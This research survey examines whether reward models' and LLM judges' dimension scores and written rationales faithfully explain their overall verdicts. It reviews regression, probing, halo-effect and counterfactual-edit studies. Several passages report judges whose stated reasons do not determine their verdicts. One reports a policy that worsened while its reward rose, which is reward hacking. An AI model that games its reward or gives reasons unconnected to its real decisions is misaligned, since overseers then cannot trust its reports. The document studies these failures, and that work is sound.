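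Saying that the dimension scores explain the overall score can mean that they predict it, influence it or faithfully describe the reasons for it, and one of these can be true without the others. A developer who only wants to estimate overall scores from dimension scores needs only prediction. A developer who changes the training data to make answers more creative is relying on influence. An engineer who reads the feedback to find out what went wrong needs it to be faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that actually produced the verdict.

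### Why a good fit is not enough

Researchers usually test prediction with a regression. If answer $i$ has the overall score $o_i$ and scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{ik}$ on $k$ dimensions, the regression finds the weights $\beta_j$ that come closest to reproducing the overall scores:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

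Here $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar{o}$ is the average score. $R^2$ is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time.

A perfect fit can still be misleading. Suppose an LLM judge bases its overall score on length alone, then fills in dimension scores to match:

| Answer | Words | Accuracy | Style | Creativity | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
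| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

$R^2$ is 1 even though accuracy had no effect on the overall score. Correcting a false claim in the first answer without changing its length would leave every score at 2. The regression also can't determine the weights, because putting all the weight on accuracy fits as well as spreading it equally across the dimensions.

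Asking the judge for the dimension scores first doesn't rule out an effect of length. The judge has the whole answer as input before it writes anything, so length could determine the dimension scores as easily as the overall score.

A rubric that predicts preferences well may not reflect how people chose. *PReMISE* (2026), which treats rubrics as measuring instruments, points out that two sets of criteria can reach similar accuracy by different mechanisms. One set might be broad and generic, and the other narrow and specific.

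### What a weighted sum explains

A dimension's influence on the overall score is easiest to work out in a weighted sum such as ArmoRM's, because anyone can calculate what each score contributed. In the earlier museum label example, answer A scored 0.76 overall and answer B scored 0.65. Accuracy put A ahead by 0.21, while style and creativity put it behind by 0.04 and 0.06, leaving a difference of 0.11.

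This breakdown gives each score's exact contribution to the overall score, but a score may not accurately measure the quality it is named after. In RM-Bench's test of Nemotron, for example, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. A large contribution from the correctness score therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

Names are even less certain when someone adds them after training. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with many internal features, which GPT-4o names based on texts that activate them. One feature, for instance, corresponds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Such a name may fit the texts GPT-4o was given but not other texts that activate the feature.

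Correlated scores make the weights hard to interpret. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the HelpSteer2 ratings, so moving weight from one to the other would change few rankings, but it would change which quality seemed to matter.

ArmoRM's heads are also only one way to divide up its overall score. Each head is a weighted sum of the same features $f$, with weights $w_i$, so for a given prompt the heads combine into a single set of weights $u$:

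$$R = \sum_i g_i \, (w_i \cdot f) = \Big(\sum_i g_i w_i\Big) \cdot f = u \cdot f$$

A different set of heads with different names could add up to the same $u$ and so give every answer the same overall score. ArmoRM's breakdown correctly describes the calculation, but it doesn't show that these 19 qualities are the right way to describe what the model rewards.

### What a written note explains

The Structural Reward Model has no such formula. Its final model takes the answer and five notes as one text, and nothing in its training guarantees that a note affects the score in the way its wording suggests. A "verification failed" note could have no effect, or the model could have learned to give higher scores to answers with long fact checks.

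Removing the fact-checking note lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points, but this shows only that the trained model does better with the note on average. Suppose removing a note lowers the number of correct verdicts on 100 pairs from 80 to 75. The removal may have changed five verdicts from right to wrong, or it may have changed 25, with 15 going from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. An engineer looking at one badly scored answer can't tell from the average whether the note affected that score.

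### What predicts human preferences

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's 2023 study found that factual errors had little weight in overall ratings. One group of people marked the errors and another gave the overall ratings, so nobody could choose error labels to match their own overall verdict. The study used Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten error types kept some weight. The other four, which included harmful content and bad grammar, each appeared in less than 1% of outputs, so their zero weights reflect how rare these errors were more than whether people mind them.

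Hosking and colleagues chose the ten error types in advance. Movva and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to find the features that distinguish the two answers in each pair. It had 32 features for each dataset and used about four of them to describe a typical pair. A language model named each feature from five examples, and the team kept only the names that also fitted other pairs.

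They then used the features to predict which answer people preferred. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average and an ordinary reward model scored 0.766. A handful of named features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The result doesn't cover factual accuracy, because the team removed questions with objectively correct answers. The text representations they used were unlikely to capture correctness.

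Some annotators also explained their choices in writing. In 5,000 pairs, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This suggests that many features reflect things people noticed, but Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not have caused the choices.

In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, the team found that emphasising environmental sustainability was associated with a win rate 34 points lower. The annotators were probably not hostile to the subject, since 75% of them described themselves as politically left or centre. When the team looked at the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise the subject even in answers where it is relevant.

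The team also tested a feature's influence by changing the training data. Chatbot Arena users often voted for an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and accuracy elsewhere hardly changed. This is much better evidence that the feature affects what reward models learn than a regression weight is.

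### Verdicts that a judge's own criteria don't predict

An LLM judge's overall verdict may not follow from its own dimension scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of question and gave an overall verdict.

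The team converted all six judgements to a scale from 1 to 5 and ran the regression described above. They also tried a more flexible version that added squares and products of the criteria:

$$\hat{o}_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \sum_{j \le \ell} \gamma_{j\ell} \, f_{ij} \, f_{i\ell}$$

The terms with $j = \ell$ are squares, and the other products allow for interactions, such as style counting for more when the answer is correct. These extra terms explained only 2 to 4% more of the variation. The table shows how much remained unexplained. The ranges cover tests with two different sets of models.

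| Judge | Extended reasoning | Unexplained variation (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 44.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 51.9 |
| QwQ-32B | No | 60.0–60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Yes | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | No | 87.4–90.5 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their own rubric. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) goes further and treats the part of the overall score that the dimension scores don't explain as bias from outside the rubric. It measures this bias as $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, which gives about 0.51 for GPT-4o mini and 0.95 for the worst DeepSeek result.

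Some of the unexplained variation may have causes other than bias. The instructions told judges to weight the criteria differently for different kinds of question, but the regression used the same weights for all, so even a judge that followed the instructions perfectly would leave some variation unexplained. Random variation between verdicts adds more, and the team counted any verdict they couldn't extract as a tie. Still, these explanations seem too weak to account for 90%, especially since GPT-4o mini did so much better with the same instructions.

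GPT-4o mini's better fit doesn't show that its scores are faithful either. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. The imaginary judge that fills in matching scores would produce the same pattern.

Turning the verdicts into a leaderboard hides the problem. When Feuer and colleagues converted GPT-4o mini's verdicts into Elo ratings, the five criteria explained almost all of the variation in the ratings. An Elo rating combines a model's results on hundreds of questions into one number, so many of the inconsistencies cancel out. A regression on a few ratings is also much easier to fit. The fit for individual verdicts is more relevant to reward models because they score individual answers during training.

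### Halo effects

High correlations between dimensions don't prove a halo effect. A student who organises an essay well probably also has good grammar, so even a perfect grader's scores for the two would be correlated. To detect a halo effect, researchers have to remove the correlation that comes from the essays themselves, for example by subtracting a trusted reference score on each dimension. If a grader who overrates an essay's grammar also tends to overrate its organisation, a general impression may be affecting both scores.

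*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) made this distinction in a preregistered audit of 12 LLM judges on student essays. The raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but the average correlation after adjustment was only 0.264. This was still higher than the human baseline of 0.148, which seemed to confirm that the judges had a stronger halo effect than people.

But the baseline came from a different scoring form. When the audit compared judges and people on the same form, the result reversed:

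| Essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The median LLM judge had a much weaker halo effect than either human rater, so developers who replace human raters with an LLM judge may get more independent dimension scores, at least for essays. Judges differ enough that developers should test the one they plan to use.

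Human raters also have trouble separating qualities of AI-written text. When Hosking and colleagues' annotators judged outputs shown with the wrong prompt, they reported more contradictions and factual errors, although neither depends on the prompt. Their ratings for repetition and formatting did not get worse. A bad overall impression therefore seems to affect ratings of qualities that take effort to check more than ratings of those visible at a glance.

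Scoring each dimension in a separate request should weaken the halo effect, because the judge no longer has its earlier scores as input. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also compared separate scoring with scoring the whole rubric at once. Under both methods, automatic judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded ratings, so separate requests evidently don't remove the errors that judges share.

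### Qualities a reward model encodes but may not use

A single-score reward model has no dimension scores to analyse, but its internal features may still contain information about separate qualities. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called MRMBench to test this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

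The method, called probing, trains a small classifier on the reward model's features without changing the model. For correctness, the classifier is trained on about 13,000 labelled answers and tested on sorting 1,038 others into correct and incorrect. A harder version uses three labels, such as correct, partially correct and incorrect. If the classifier does well, the features contain information about the quality it was trained to detect.

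The table shows accuracy on the easier version. GPM and QRM are reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the first column is the chat model they started from. RM-Gemma is a much smaller reward model.

| Dimension | Llama 3.1 8B chat | QRM 8B | GPM 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
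| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 79.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 74.4 |

The chat model scores nearly as well as the reward models. The gap is also small for the older Llama 3 8B, where the chat model scores 71.8% and two reward models built on it score about 76%. Huo and colleagues say their baselines "have been trained as reward models", which could mean that the baselines had some preference training too. But they discuss the results as a comparison between reward models and the models they were built on.

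The averages are less impressive than they look. Five reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three score exactly 82.2% on verbosity, probably because their classifiers chose the more common label almost every time. If RM-Gemma's column mostly reflects this too, then choosing the more common label averages about 74%, and we can conclude little about most of the dimensions from the chat model's 75.2%.

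The exception is harmlessness, on which the chat model scores 80.4%, far above the 54.5% that guessing seems to give. The chat model therefore encodes whether an answer is harmful, even though it doesn't produce a reward. A reward model built on it could keep this information without using it to compute the reward, so a successful probe doesn't show that the information affects the reward.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each one to train a policy. Reward models with higher MRMBench scores produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8 on every dimension. More training data probably improved both the probe results and the policies, so the correlations don't show that the reward models used each dimension when scoring answers.

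The team then tried to identify which dimensions affect an individual reward, with a method called inference-time probing. They grouped labelled answers by their features and calculated the centre $c_i$ of each group. For a new answer with features $h$, they measured the distance to each centre:

$$d_i = \lVert h - c_i \rVert_2$$

They take a small distance as a sign that the reward depends strongly on that dimension. For example, the features for a question about making a pipe bomb are close to the harmlessness centres.

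However, the distance doesn't depend on how the reward model uses its features. Suppose there are only two features and the reward equals the first. Answers with features (2, 1) and (2, 5) both get a reward of 2. If a harmlessness centre is at (2, 1), their distances from it are 0 and 4, so the method would give very different estimates of reliance on harmlessness for two rewards calculated the same way. A better test of influence is to remove a direction from the features and measure the change in reward, as Fein and colleagues did with verbosity.

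The distances may still help detect unreliable rewards. Huo and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and discarded answers that were far from every centre. The policy won 62.5% of comparisons with its starting model, against 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. These win rates come from a single training run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

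### Changing one quality at a time

The most direct way to test how a quality influences the overall score is to edit only that quality in an answer and score it again. Changing "air scatters blue light" to "air absorbs blue light" should lower the accuracy score and the overall score but leave the style score about the same. Rewriting the sentence in simpler words should change the style score but not the accuracy score.

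Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being judged and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Both kinds of edit are necessary because a judge that gives every answer the same score passes the first test, and one that reacts to any edit passes the second.

Agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for these tests. Chen and colleagues trained simple models that use only the surface form of the two answers, and the models reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing what an answer says.

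Hosking and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on people by varying the tone of outputs. Changing the tone moved the accuracy ratings in the wrong direction. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, but the researchers' own check found fewer, probably because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the written rationales of generative reward models. They made a small edit to one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to add or remove an important fault, then checked whether the model's rationale changed accordingly. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0%.

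The DeCert training method raised the first figure to 88.9% and lowered the second to 11.1%. For a judge based on Qwen3-8B, updates rose from 87.2% to 93.4% and outdated claims fell from 30.5% to 7.3%.

DeCert scores a rationale on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important differences, and whether it supports the verdict. For the last of these, it gives each criterion a value $d_k$ from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better), and assumes the worst about anything the rationale leaves out. If the criteria have weights $\omega_k$ and the verdict $v$ is 1 for A and −1 for B, the support is

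$$B(v) = \min_{d} \; v \sum_k \omega_k d_k$$

where the minimum covers every set of values that fits the rationale. For general prompts, correctness and instruction-following each have a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale shows that A is more correct and more complete and that the two are equally clear, but leaves out instruction-following. The support for A is then 0.30 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.30 = 0.25. A still wins even if B follows the instructions better. If the rationale leaves out completeness as well, the support falls to −0.25, and the stated reasons no longer justify the verdict.

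Sun and colleagues used these scores to choose training pairs, including pairs in which both rationales reached the correct verdict but one gave better reasons. The trained judges were also less affected by reversing the order of the two answers. The original Llama judge gave the same verdict after a reversal in 61.2% of cases, compared with 74.2% after training. When the order changes the verdict, a rationale that discusses only the answers' quality can't fully explain that verdict.

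These results show that training can make rationales more responsive to the evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean the rationale produces the verdict. A judge could detect the edited fault, change its verdict for some other reason, and still write an accurate rationale.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Another approach is to compare a judge's reasons with those that people gave for the same choice. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided expert explanations into separate points and counted how many of them a judge's five main reasons matched. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague reason couldn't count several times.

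In one example, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred answer B because A left out the game's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, although B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller model o3-mini both chose B. The output from o3 covered three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's covered none and listed B's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" label as strengths.

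Across the whole test, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. The best models recovered only about 40% of those points.

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues trained one judge with a reward for the right verdict, and another with that reward multiplied by a score for how well its reasons matched the experts' reasons.

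| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdict | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts' points recovered, general prompts (%) | 25.05 | 21.08 | 37.18 |
| Experts' points recovered, creative writing (%) | 23.85 | 16.77 | 25.26 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing (%) | 17.76 | 61.97 | 0.05 |

Both judges earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts during training, so monitoring that reward would not have revealed the difference. The judge trained on reasons also produced a better policy, which scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, against 62.0% for the other judge's policy.

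When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. This is unusually clear evidence that a judge's written reasons need not determine its verdict.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge reaches the correct verdict but gives a rationale that misses the real difference between the answers. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, a set of preferences with expert explanations.

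| Judge | Correct verdicts (%) | Share of those with a mismatched rationale (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 |

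RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B choose correctly about equally often, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the poor reasons RRM-32B gives for its choices. That is plausible, but the two judges could differ in many other ways.

The mismatch rates also depend on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference rationales and judged whether other rationales matched them. Its own rate of 5.6%, the lowest in the study, is therefore probably too low. For HelpSteer3, it wrote the references by summarising people's explanations. For the other two benchmarks, Lai and colleagues gave it the correct verdict and had it write reasons to fit, so those references could be after-the-fact justifications.

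People don't always know why they preferred something, so their explanations can be wrong too. A judge's feedback is more useful when its reasons match theirs, but the judge could learn to list the reasons experts usually give while something else determines its verdict.

### Falsifying a note

A better test of faithfulness is to change the written reasons themselves and see what happens to the score. This would work well for the Structural Reward Model, whose notes are a separate part of the input. Sun and colleagues edited the answer and checked the rationale. Here, the experimenter would edit the fact-checking note, keep the prompt, the answer and the other four notes the same, and measure the change in the overall score:

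$$\Delta = R(p, r, t^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{t}^{(k)}, \dots, t^{(5)}) - R(p, r, t^{(1)}, \dots, t^{(k)}, \dots, t^{(5)})$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $r$ the answer, $t^{(k)}$ the original note and $\tilde{t}^{(k)}$ the false one.

The test becomes more informative if the experimenter also makes a false version of the answer and combines each version with each note. The scores might look like this:

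| Answer | Note reports "passed" | Note reports "failed" |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| False | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Making the answer false lowers the score by only 0.1 if the note stays the same, while changing the note lowers it by 0.5. A model with these scores would rely mostly on the fact check, so the note would be a good explanation of the score. If the 0.4 and the 0.8 were swapped, the model would rely mostly on the answer, and the note would explain little of the score.

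As a control, the experimenter needs to reword a note without changing its meaning, which should barely affect the score. If rewording changes the score as much as falsifying the note does, the model is reacting to the wording. Falsifying the fact check should also have a different effect from swapping in another answer's style note. The experimenter should report how often the ranking of two answers changes as well as the average change in score, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

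False notes may also be unlike anything in the final model's training data, which could make its scores erratic. Using real mistakes from the fact-checking branch would reduce this problem. The experimenter could have the branch write several notes on the same answer, then compare the final model's scores after a correct note and after a mistaken one.

The same procedure works for a generative reward model that writes a critique before its verdict. The experimenter would replace one point in the critique and have the model generate the verdict again from there. If the verdict stays the same after every important point has been reversed, the critique was not the reason for it.
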